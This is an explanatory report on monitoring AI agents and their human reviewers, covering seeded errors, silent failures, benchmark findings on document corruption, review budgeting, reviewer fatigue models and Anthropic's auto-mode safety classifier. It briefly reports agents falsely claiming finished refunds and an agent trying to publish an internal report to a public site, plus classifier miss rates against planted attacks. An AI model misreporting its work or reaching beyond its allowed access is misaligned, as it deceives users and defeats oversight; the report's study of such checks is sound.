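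Reviewers' stated confidence is also more useful alongside seeded errors, which can measure the reviewers' accuracy. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an AI system's work. High confidence with low accuracy would point to complacency.

### Objections to seeding

The airport evidence justifies the worry that seeded faults are easier to catch than real ones. The shop can measure the difference by comparing the catch rate for seeds with the rate from a random audit of real tickets. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeds but the audit puts their catch rate for real faults between 12% and 31%, the seeds are too easy. Even easy seeds can reveal a decline over time if their difficulty stays the same and some reviewers miss them.

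#### Seeding changes how people search

Reviewers who know about the seeded faults may check more carefully than usual. If the organisation seeds faults all year, this is mostly a benefit, because real faults get the extra attention too. If it seeds them for only one week a year, the result will only show how carefully reviewers checked that week.

The improvement may not extend to every kind of fault. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two kinds of rare target, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection of a kind that the researchers never planted improved little. The targets were letters on a screen, so the result may not carry over to tickets, but a shop that plants only missing refunds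 could well teach its reviewers to look for those and neglect wrong amounts.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a parallel in AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked up more figures when it was told that drafts contained a wrong figure more often. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people. Still, the result suggests that the shop should be careful about how much it announces. Reviewers should know that seeding happens, but they don't need to know how often.

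#### Surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. Once a score affects pay, reviewers have a reason to hunt for planted errors, warn colleagues about them, or override anything that looks like a test.

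Ten seeds a month are too few to judge one person fairly, so a small organisation loses little by reporting only team results. Coney also recommends sharing results anonymously with the whole team, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reporting only team results would, however, leave a seriously careless reviewer undetected for longer. It is still worth talking to a reviewer who misses all ten seeds in a month, since someone with an 80% catch rate would do so about once in ten million months.

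#### More false overrides

Seeding could also make reviewers reject more good work. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading at the same workload, using simulated breast scans and mostly student volunteers. In double reading, two people searched each image independently and a third settled their disagreements. With planted targets, one person searched each image, and the planting raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people in the planted condition found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. They had become more willing to report a target but were no better at telling which images contained one.

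Becker and colleagues found no rise in false alarms, which stayed below about 2%. Their targets were letters that were easy to recognise once a person looked at them, whereas the simulated tumours resembled the background. They also planted fewer targets, raising the share of trials with one from 10% to 25%. A missing refund is more like the letters, because a reviewer can check whether it is in the payment record, while a refund that breaks a vague policy is harder to recognise, as the tumours were.

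The shop's 50 seeds would raise the share of faulty tickets only from 3.1% to 3.6%, so they would probably change reviewers' criterion very little in either direction. Seeding at this rate is useful for measurement but shouldn't be expected to cure complacency. The shop can check for harm by auditing overrides. If the false override rate doubled from 1% to 2%, reviewers would reject another 95 correct refunds a month. Rechecking those at ten minutes each would take about 16 hours, twice as long as reviewing the seeds.

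## How failures accumulate before anyone notices

A faulty refund that gets past the reviewer stays hidden until a customer complains or someone checks the payment records. The *silent period* is the time from the start of a failure until a person notices it. The number of hidden failures at any moment depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long they stay silent:

undetected faults present = new undetected faults per month × average silent period in months

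Each month, the careless reviewer from the earlier example catches 20% of 300 faulty refunds and lets 240 through. If each one stays hidden for two months, the shop has about 480 unpaid customers it doesn't know about. At $80 each, it owes them $38,400.

Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law, and it holds once both quantities have been steady for a while. With a new agent, the number of hidden faults climbs to 480 over the first two months and then levels off, because complaints then arrive as fast as new faults. A manager who hears from 240 unpaid customers every month may think the problem is under control because the number of complaints never grows, but at any time another 480 unpaid customers have not yet complained.

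Raising the reviewer's catch rate to 60% would halve the number of hidden faults to 240. Cutting the silent period to one month would have the same effect, although it would not prevent any faults. For refunds that the agent never issued, a nightly query for missing refund records would reduce the number of hidden faults much further. If all 240 faults were unissued refunds, about eight would be hidden at any time.

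The formula uses the mean silent period, which a few very long silences can dominate. Suppose 216 of each month's 240 customers complain after one month and the other 24 never do, so the shop finds those cases only after 11 months. The median silence is one month, but the mean is two. The 24 slow cases a month account for 24 × 11 = 264 of the 480 hidden faults, or more than half.

The faults that stay hidden longest are also the easiest to leave out of the average. If the agent started work in January, the shop's records at the end of June would contain only faults that took one month to surface. The shop would estimate 240 hidden faults, but the true number would be 216 + 24 × 6 = 360.

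### Faults that feed later work

So far, each fault costs the shop one refund. The damage grows faster if later work relies on the faulty result. Suppose the agent keeps notes on company policy and reads them in later runs. Once a month it writes down a wrong rule, such as a 90-day limit on returns when the policy allows only 30. Each wrong note causes 150 wrong refunds a month until somebody deletes it.

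| Months since the first wrong note | Wrong notes | Wrong refunds so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | 450 |
| 3 | 3 | 900 |
| 6 | 6 | 3,150 |

Between the first month and the sixth, the number of wrong notes grows sixfold and the number of wrong refunds grows 21-fold. Deleting the wrong notes prevents new wrong refunds but leaves 3,150 old ones to correct.

Such errors spread further the longer they go undetected. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents work unusually well in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to verify it. In long-range planning, nothing shows whether a plan was the best one available, so early errors compound with every later step.

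Repairs can spread a fault too. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents on groups of linked projects whose source information changed. In one group, an agent's attempted repair made the packaging consistent with a product that was itself incorrect. The number of failed local checks fell from three to two, so anyone watching only those checks would have thought the repair had helped, but the number of items that were wrong rose from four to six.

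#### Twenty edits to the same document

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark measures how much damage builds up when a language model edits one document many times. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, describes it as a stress test for delegated work that gets little checking between steps. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation.

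Writing a correct answer for every edit would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers chose edits that a model can undo. For example, one instruction might ask the model to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the next might ask it to merge the files again. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same content as the original. A program written for each field extracts and compares the content of both versions, so that changes in formatting or style don't count as damage. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

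Three of the strongest models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. Microsoft Research reports a range of 19% to 34% for strong models, but an average of less than 1% for Python code.

The damage depended heavily on document length. The table shows how much content GPT-5.4 preserved at each length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

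| Document length | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90% | 72% | 60% |

A company that tested the model with two edits to a short document would see a 3% loss and have little warning of the 40% loss after 20 edits to a long document.

A few bad round trips, each losing at least ten percentage points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a loss that large in the first round trip, and 55% had one by the end. Someone who spot-checked a single edit would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

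Weaker models mostly did damage by deleting content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger before and after an edit would reveal a deleted entry but not a changed amount, so stronger models may do less damage, but damage that is harder to find.

The loss kept accumulating but didn't accelerate. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content after ten round trips. It would have preserved 56% if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip. In a longer test that repeated the same edits for 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 59%, and the figure was still falling.

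Giving the models tools to run code and edit files didn't help. With tools, GPT-5.4 preserved 68% after 20 interactions, slightly less than without them. The researchers used a simple set of tools, and Microsoft Research argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test any such system. It also didn't check whether the model did what the user wanted, so a model that ignored both instructions in a round trip would score perfectly for returning an undamaged document.

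The 25% figure probably overstates the damage current models would do. GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved only 15% of the content, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%, and stronger models have appeared since.

Newer benchmarks suggest that keeping a whole document correct is still harder than making one edit. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the rest of the document, for instance leaving outdated or misplaced parts in a PDF after changing individual pages. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits. Neither benchmark repeats the DELEGATE-52 test, so they don't show how much content a current model would lose over 20 interactions.

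### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Benchmarks can't show how long a failure would stay hidden from the people who rely on an agent's work. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Wu's study of a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Wu analysed 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which a failure reached the live system and continued while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

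The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md, a name the software reserved. If that file contained any text, the software told the model to reply with a short acknowledgment whenever nothing needed attention. Another component removed the acknowledgment from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the agent answered every message with the acknowledgment and the user received nothing, even though every component was working as designed.

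The 60-day silence involved backups to an external disk. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded the empty results as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the real one in the operating system's log. The refund shop could have the same problem if its nightly query lost permission to read the payment records and reported zero missing refunds.

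Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed depended more on how far the fault was from anything that observed it than on how complicated the code was. Ordinary coding errors usually surfaced at the next test or run. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from gaps between simple parts, such as a job that appeared in the system's list but that nobody had added to the schedule.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks by the end of the study, and these had kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and does no programming during that time.

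#### How an encoding error became a "platform crisis"

The invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face came from a nightly job that asked a language model to pick out important points from about 290 notes, then asked it to analyze the themes they shared. One note contained a malformed character, which cut off a request partway through. The software that passed requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

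The function that handled these requests printed error messages to the same channel as its results. The script that called it saved everything from that channel, so it stored the error messages as if they were points from the notes. The model then looked for shared themes in the error messages and produced the false analysis.

Wu made several repairs, including removing malformed characters and telling the models not to invent facts. The most important was a small change that sent the error messages to a separate channel, which stopped the chain of failures regardless of what had caused the original error. A better model might have recognised the error messages, but it still couldn't have written a useful digest without the notes.

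#### The 67 checks that tested nothing

Sixty-seven of the system's checks had never worked. Each check was a small piece of code stored under a label in a configuration file. The code for these checks was stored under a different label from the one the program looked for. For months, the program found no code to run for them, raised no error and recorded a pass each time.

Wu discovered the problem by trying to make a new check fail. A check that always passes may mean the system is healthy or the check is broken, and only a real fault can show which. So Wu introduces the fault that each new check should catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and removes the fault. Doing this also exposed checks that searched the code for a piece of text and found it in their own instructions.

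The shop could test its nightly query by deleting a refund record from a test copy of its database and confirming that the query reports it missing, much as planting a faulty ticket tests a reviewer. The query runs the same way every night, while a reviewer can tire, so one test is enough until somebody changes the query, the database or its permissions.

Sabotage, like planted tickets, covers only faults that somebody thought to try. In a broader test, Wu damaged the system in 16 ways, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after the first attempts had revealed gaps and Wu had added more checks.

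#### Preventing repeats and preventing surprises

Wu also found that the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could not have prevented it, though in two cases they could have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check the part of the system that failed. After Wu added new checks, the system could at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

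The study included only incidents in which the automatic indicators had stayed green, so it left out any fault the checks had caught in time. The zero therefore shows that the checks missed some failures, but not what share of all failures they missed.

The 13 of 15 figure is better evidence that checks can stop known faults from returning, provided they cover the whole system. In one case, Wu added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Faults didn't return once a scanner checked all the code for them, but some scanners had been running for only a few weeks.

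All of this comes from one system, and no independent person checked how Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build and run it, classified its failures. The 70% figure is approximate and comes from an owner who reads the output unusually closely, so most companies would probably discover fewer failures this way. The study also excludes failures that were still silent when it ended, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

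### Seeing a slow change

A gradual decline is harder to notice than a breakdown, partly because companies usually know how much work an agent does long before they know how well it does it. CX Today's *When Customer Service Doesn’t Go Swimmingly* gives the example of the instalment-payment company Klarna, which initially said its AI assistant could do the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that putting cost first had resulted in "lower quality" and said Klarna would invest in human support. He was referring to quality in general, so his admission isn't evidence that the assistant reported unfinished work as done.

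The refund shop can learn about quality from *delayed outcomes*, events that show weeks later whether a refund worked. Customers reopen their tickets, banks return payments, and some buyers ask their card company to reverse the original charge. These signals miss some failed refunds because some unpaid customers give up. Their advantage is that neither the agent nor the reviewer produces them.

#### Comparing tickets of the same age

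Recent work looks better than it is because its failures haven't had time to surface. The remedy is to group tickets into *cohorts* by the month they closed and compare the cohorts at the same age. Suppose the shop counts reopened tickets at the end of October, with 9,800 claimed refunds in each cohort.

| Month closed | Reopened within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
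| June | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| July | 41 | 112 | 153 |
| August | 60 | 165 | Too early |
| September | 62 | Too early | Too early |

Customers reopened 62 of the September tickets within 30 days, about 55% more than the 40 June tickets they reopened in the same length of time. September still has the lowest total so far because its tickets have had the least time to be reopened. Something went wrong in August, and anyone comparing the 30-day counts could have seen it by the end of September.

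The shop can also estimate September's eventual total. In June, 40 of the 150 reopened tickets, or 27%, came back within 30 days. If September follows the same pattern, the total will be about 62 / 0.27, or 230. But the pattern could change. If a new agent writes more reassuring messages, unpaid customers may wait longer before they complain, and the agent will look better at 30 days than it is.

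#### Adding up small differences

A weekly count can rise for a long time without any single week looking unusual. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart detects such a rise by adding up how far each week exceeds a reference value:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

Here xₜ is the count in week t, r is the reference value, and the sum S starts at 0. Weeks with counts below r lower S, but never below 0. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h.

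Suppose customers normally reopen 10 tickets a week and the shop wants to notice a rise to 14. It sets r to 12, halfway between the two, and h to 10.

| Week | Reopened tickets | Minus the reference value of 12 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 15 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 16 | +4 | 10 |
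| 10 | 14 | +2 | 12 (alarm) |

Reopened tickets average ten a week in the first four weeks and 14 in the next six. The chart gives its alarm in the sixth week after the rise. The shop might instead investigate any week with 20 or more reopened tickets, since counts that vary only by chance around an average of ten almost never reach 20. That rule would have given no alarm in this example, and on average it would take about 13 weeks to detect a rise to 14. Each rule would give a false alarm only once every few years.

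The shop must keep the normal level fixed, because if it recalculated that level each month from the latest figures, a slow decline would raise the baseline along with the count and the alarm might never go off. The baseline should also come from a period whose quality somebody has checked, since the chart detects only changes. If the shop was already failing to pay 240 customers a month when it started the chart, those failures would count as normal.

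An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The number of reopened tickets could rise because the agent or the reviewer got worse, banks got slower, or the shop gained customers. A shop whose volume varies should therefore chart the share of tickets that are reopened instead of the number.

#### A falling override rate

The same tools help interpret a falling override rate, which can mean a better agent, a worse reviewer, or both. The table uses the earlier example, in which overrides fell from 275 a month to about 155, and assumes that half of the unpaid customers reopen their tickets within 60 days.

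| | Before | Better agent | Worse reviewer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty refunds a month | 300 | 97 | 300 | 150 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Overrides | 275 | 155 | 155 | 157 |
| Faulty refunds approved | 120 | 39 | 240 | 90 |
| Tickets reopened within 60 days | 60 | about 20 | 120 | 45 |

Planted faults can reveal a large drop in the reviewer's catch rate within a month or so. Reopened tickets take longer to reveal a change, but they show what happened to customers. The number of reopened tickets would fall by two-thirds if the agent improved and double if the reviewer got worse.

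The case in the last column is the hardest to recognise because the reviewer is getting worse while the results for customers improve. A manager who watched only reopened tickets would see nothing wrong. If a software update then raised the agent's faulty refunds back to 300 a month, the reviewer would let 180 through, compared with 120 before.

### When approvals become labels

A missed fault can also damage the tools the shop uses to find later ones. The shop might use old verdicts to train a detector, to choose examples for the agent to imitate, or to test a new model. Each use treats an approval as a *label*, a record that the work was correct, even if the reviewer never opened the ticket.

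The careless reviewer's verdicts would produce these labels in one month:

| | Labelled correct (approved) | Labelled faulty (overridden) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 9,405 | 95 |
| Faulty refund | 240 | 60 |

Most of the labels are right, but 240 of the 300 faulty refunds are labelled "correct", and 95 of the 155 refunds labelled "faulty" are fine. Suppose the shop uses these labels to compare two detectors. The first flags exactly the 300 faulty refunds. Only 60 of those are labelled "faulty", so its precision appears to be 20%, and it seems to have found only 39% of the faults. The second copies the reviewer's verdicts, mistakes included, so it gets a perfect score on both measures and the shop would choose it.

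Training on the same labels may do less harm if the reviewer misses faults at random. A faulty refund would still be 20 times as likely as a correct one to be labeled "faulty", and a detector could learn from that difference. The danger is greater when the reviewer always misses the same kind of fault. If the reviewer never overrode the agent when it promised a refund but didn't issue it, the detector would learn that such tickets are normal. It would stop flagging them, the reviewer would approve even more of them, and those approvals would become labels in the next round of training.

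Tests of a new agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop replays the 9,645 approved tickets and gives a new agent credit whenever its result matches the old one. An agent that repeated every old mistake would score 100%, while one that handled every ticket properly would differ on the 240 faulty ones and score 97.5%.

Wu found a version of this problem in ordinary software tests. A function looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else. The tests passed because the programmer had made the same wrong assumption when arranging the test files. The live system ran for five days without a filter that depended on the file.

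The shop can avoid the loop by taking its labels from payment records and careful audits. It should store the source of each label, treat approvals of unopened tickets as unlabelled, and keep some audited tickets out of training to test new detectors on.

Verified labels take a long time to produce, but the shop may not need many. In Advani's experiments, a classifier applied to a new business recovered much of its accuracy with 50 to 100 examples each of real and false success. To find 50 false successes at random, the shop would have to read about 1,630 tickets, which would take about 270 hours. If it read only tickets flagged by a detector that is right 30% of the time, it would need about 28 hours, but it would mostly find the kinds of fault the detector already catches. Some of the examples therefore have to come from unflagged tickets.

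## Deciding what people should review and when to intervene

Suppose the shop can pay for 1,000 careful checks a month, or about 167 hours of work at ten minutes each. It has to choose which of 9,800 claimed refunds to check, and the tickets most likely to be faulty aren't always the ones most worth checking.

### Dividing a fixed number of checks

The shop can rank tickets by expected loss, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss it would cause. A flagged $80 refund with a 30% chance of being faulty has an expected loss of $24. An unflagged $3,000 refund with a 1% chance has an expected loss of $30, so it ranks slightly higher. An ordinary unflagged $80 refund has a chance of about 0.9%, so its expected loss is less than a dollar, well below the $5 cost of a careful check.

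A shop that followed this ranking alone would never check an ordinary unflagged ticket. Those tickets make up about nine-tenths of the total, and the shop knows their fault rate is low only because it has checked some of them. It therefore has to set aside part of its review budget for a random audit to measure that rate.

Suppose the shop checks every refund above $500, just over half of the other flagged tickets, and a random 400 of the rest.

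| Group | Tickets | Checked | Faults found | Tickets each check represents | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Other flagged refunds | 700 | 400 | 119 | 1.75 | 208 |
| All other refunds | 8,900 | 400 | 4 | 22.25 | 89 |
| Total | 9,800 | 1,000 | 133 | – | 307 |

The checks found faults in 133 of 1,000 tickets, or 13.3%, but that isn't the shop's fault rate, because the shop deliberately checked the suspicious tickets more often. To correct for this, it counts each fault as many times as the number of tickets that the check represents:

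estimated faults = sum of 1 / πᵢ over all the faults found

πᵢ is the probability that ticket i was checked. For ordinary tickets it is 400 / 8,900, so each fault found there counts as 22.25 faults. The estimate is 307 faults, or 3.1% of refunds, close to the true figure of 300. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works only if the shop sets the probabilities in advance and picks tickets at random within each group. If an auditor picks tickets that look odd, the probabilities are unknown and the weights are wrong.

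The formula also works only if the random share is above zero. If ordinary tickets had no chance of being checked, 1 / πᵢ would be undefined for them, and no weighting of the other groups could account for their faults.

The estimate is imprecise because the random sample contained only four faults. The 95% confidence interval for faults among ordinary tickets runs from about 35 to 226, so the total could be anywhere from about 250 to 440.

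Random checks are expensive if the shop judges them by the faults they catch. Moving 300 of them to the unchecked flagged tickets would find about 89 faults instead of three. The case for keeping some is that agents develop new faults. Suppose an update causes 150 failures a month of a kind the detector doesn't recognise. The results from the flagged tickets would look the same as before. The chance that n random checks include at least one of the new failures is

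1 − (1 − 150 / 8,900)ⁿ

which is nearly 100% for 400 checks, 82% for 100 and 35% for 25. A shop that trusts its detector could reasonably cut the random audit to 100 tickets, but cutting it to 25 would leave new faults unseen in most months.

### When more review lets more faults through

The analysis so far does not account for reviewers getting worse as their workload grows. If they do, sending them more items can reduce the number of faults they catch. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect for a coding agent. A guard, software that scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, allows the low-scoring actions and escalates the others to a person. The escalation rate is the share of actions it escalates.

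Turan's reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for 25 reviews, loses two percentage points with each further one, and stays at 20% from the 65th review onward.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. The guard missed some of these actions when it escalated too few, and the tired reviewer missed some when the guard escalated too many.

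| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The benefit of escalating less comes entirely from the assumed reviewer fatigue. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

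The order of the queue matters too, because an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action. Turan's formula implies that if every action were escalated to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and all 83 dangerous ones came first, the reviewer would miss about 37% of them, compared with 42% at the supposedly best escalation rate. A refund reviewer can start each day with the riskiest tickets, but a person supervising a coding agent can't rearrange the queue because the agent is waiting for an answer.

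#### An assumed curve

Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than fitted to human data, and calls for a human study to measure it. Anthropic's paid testers got worse as sessions went on, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Turan's reviewer, by contrast, starts out perfect.

Turan credits FALCON with the idea that a reviewer tires as the system sends them more work. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) had described FALCON two months earlier in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It decides whether an AI model or a person should classify each image in a session. It counts the images the person has already handled, whereas earlier systems of this kind assumed that people perform equally well all day.

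FALCON's simulated person warms up before tiring. If n is the number of images handled so far, accuracy during the warm-up is

w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / a)²

and after the first a images it is

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − b)))

The person's accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w_peak and then declines toward w_base. The decline is steepest around image b, and k sets how abrupt it is. With one of the paper's example settings, accuracy in a 200-image session rises from 90% to 100% over the first ten images, then falls to 85% by the 75th and about 72% by the 100th. The image count restarts with each new session, as if the person had rested.

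FALCON learned by trial and error when to give work to a person, within a set limit on that person's share. On four image collections, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of work tested. But those tests used simulated people, based on the same family of fatigue curves that FALCON had trained on. Zhang and colleagues took the curves' general shape from psychological research on fatigue, which makes it plausible, but they didn't test it on anyone reviewing an agent's work.

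#### A test that doesn't need the curve

The shop doesn't need to know the shape of the curve to decide whether to send everything to a reviewer. Over 20 working days, it handles 490 claimed refunds a day, about 15 of them faulty. Its classifier flags about 36 of the 490, including 11 of the faulty ones. One reviewer with Turan's curve and a capacity of 50 would catch all 11 if they saw only the flagged tickets, but about five if they saw all 490.

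More generally, sending everything catches more faults only if

catch rate on the full queue > detector's recall × catch rate on flagged tickets

Suppose the classifier's recall is 72% and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults in a short, flagged queue. Together they catch about 58% of all faults, so full review is better only if the reviewer catches more than that in the long queue. If recall on new kinds of request is only 40%, full review needs to catch more than 32% of those faults to be better. The shop could try each arrangement for a month, using seeded errors to measure and compare the catch rates.

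### Replacing routine approvals with a classifier

If people approve routine actions without looking, a company can stop asking them to approve each one. Anthropic did this on 14 August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. A classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

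In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a tired user might well have approved it, mistaking it for a routine upload.

Besides running an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. The sessions came from May and June 2026, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged them all for review. A model graded each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic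 tested.

#### What the session data can support

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions in each group.

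Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on production systems, where an agent can do more damage. That would raise the manual figure even if approval prompts worked well. The sample covers only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

On the other hand, auto mode's advantage could be larger per action than per session. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, so each session probably contains more actions and more chances to do harm.

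Errors by the grading model matter most if they differ between the groups. If the grader caught every harmful session but also wrongly marked 2% of harmless ones as harmful in both groups, the true rates would be about 4.4% for manual sessions and 0.4% for auto mode, a wider relative gap than the published one. If it instead wrongly marked 4% of harmless manual sessions and no auto mode sessions, the true rate would be about 2.4% in both. Having people grade a random sample from each group, without knowing the mode, would help show whether the grader's errors differ between them.

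The session data are therefore weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm. The tester experiment is stronger evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands, but it also has limits.

#### What the classifier misses

The classifier allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. If a team's agents attempted ten such commands a month, about one would run. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these aren't the miss rates in real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

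The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the agent has finished the task. If a refund agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, the classifier has no action to block, and the false claim reaches the customer. Automated approval therefore does little to catch false reports of success, so outcomes need to be checked separately.

Software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out the missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation. He also plans to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access has an advantage over both kinds of approval because it doesn't depend on anyone watching. For example, a refund agent with a $500 limit can't pay out more by mistake.

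#### Redesigning the human's part

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the fault lies in how software presents decisions to people. They treat expert attention as scarce and propose asking for it less often, at points where judgement matters, while software checks whatever doesn't need judgement. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the reviewer could see how they fit. Before a consequential step, the software might offer alternatives or prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind their approval.

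Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the reviewer's job. A person who benefits from the agent's output shouldn't be the one to approve it, and employers should drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny. Breaks and rotation would limit fatigue, and regular work without AI would maintain reviewers' skills. They don't expect better explanations alone to be enough, because an explanation can be wrong and can steer the reader toward the agent's answer.

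Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which offers some support for having people review larger units of work. But Mitchell and colleagues argue for and list ideas without testing them together, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

Both sides want people to see fewer routine prompts, but they disagree about whether better-designed human review could do the job Anthropic gave the classifier. Anthropic compared the classifier with approval prompts as people use them now, which may be the weakest form of human review, so its results can't settle the question. A fair test would randomly assign developers to ordinary prompts, the classifier, or batch review with automatic pre-checks, and count the harmful actions that ran in each group.

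Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours a classifier for frequent, low-stakes actions, where people catch few problems. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems.

### From measurements to a decision

A manager who sees a poor result has to decide whether to improve the reviewers, the agent or the checks around them. The manager can usually choose by looking at four measurements together, but no single one is enough. In the table, silent periods are averages, and every reviewer overrides 1% of correct refunds.

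| Verified success | Catch rate | Override rate | Silent period | Faults approved a month | Hidden at any time | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 2.8% | 1 month | 120 | 120 | Normal level: keep measuring |
| 95% | 20% | 1.6% | 1 month | 240 | 240 | Retrain reviewers or redesign their work |
| 92% | 60% | 4.6% | 1 month | 240 | 240 | Narrow the agent's permissions |
| 95% | 60% | 2.8% | 4 months | 120 | 480 | Add outcome checks |
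| 92% | 20% | 2.2% | 4 months | 480 | 1,920 | Stop the agent |

Reviewers miss 240 unpaid customers each month whether their catch rate falls from 60% to 20% or the agent's faults double. The two problems need different remedies, because retraining reviewers wouldn't fix an agent that had got worse, and restricting a sound agent wouldn't get reviewers to read the tickets.

The override rate is least helpful in the case that calls for stopping the agent. The number of hidden faults is then 16 times the normal level, but the override rate is 2.2%, close to the normal 2.8%, because the agent's extra faults raise the rate while the reviewer's inattention lowers it.

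#### Choosing the remedy

Retraining suits reviewers who open the right records but misread them. If the log shows that reviewers approve tickets without opening them, a shorter queue, rotation or the removal of a daily quota will probably help the shop more than retraining. The shop should then seed new errors to check whether the change worked.

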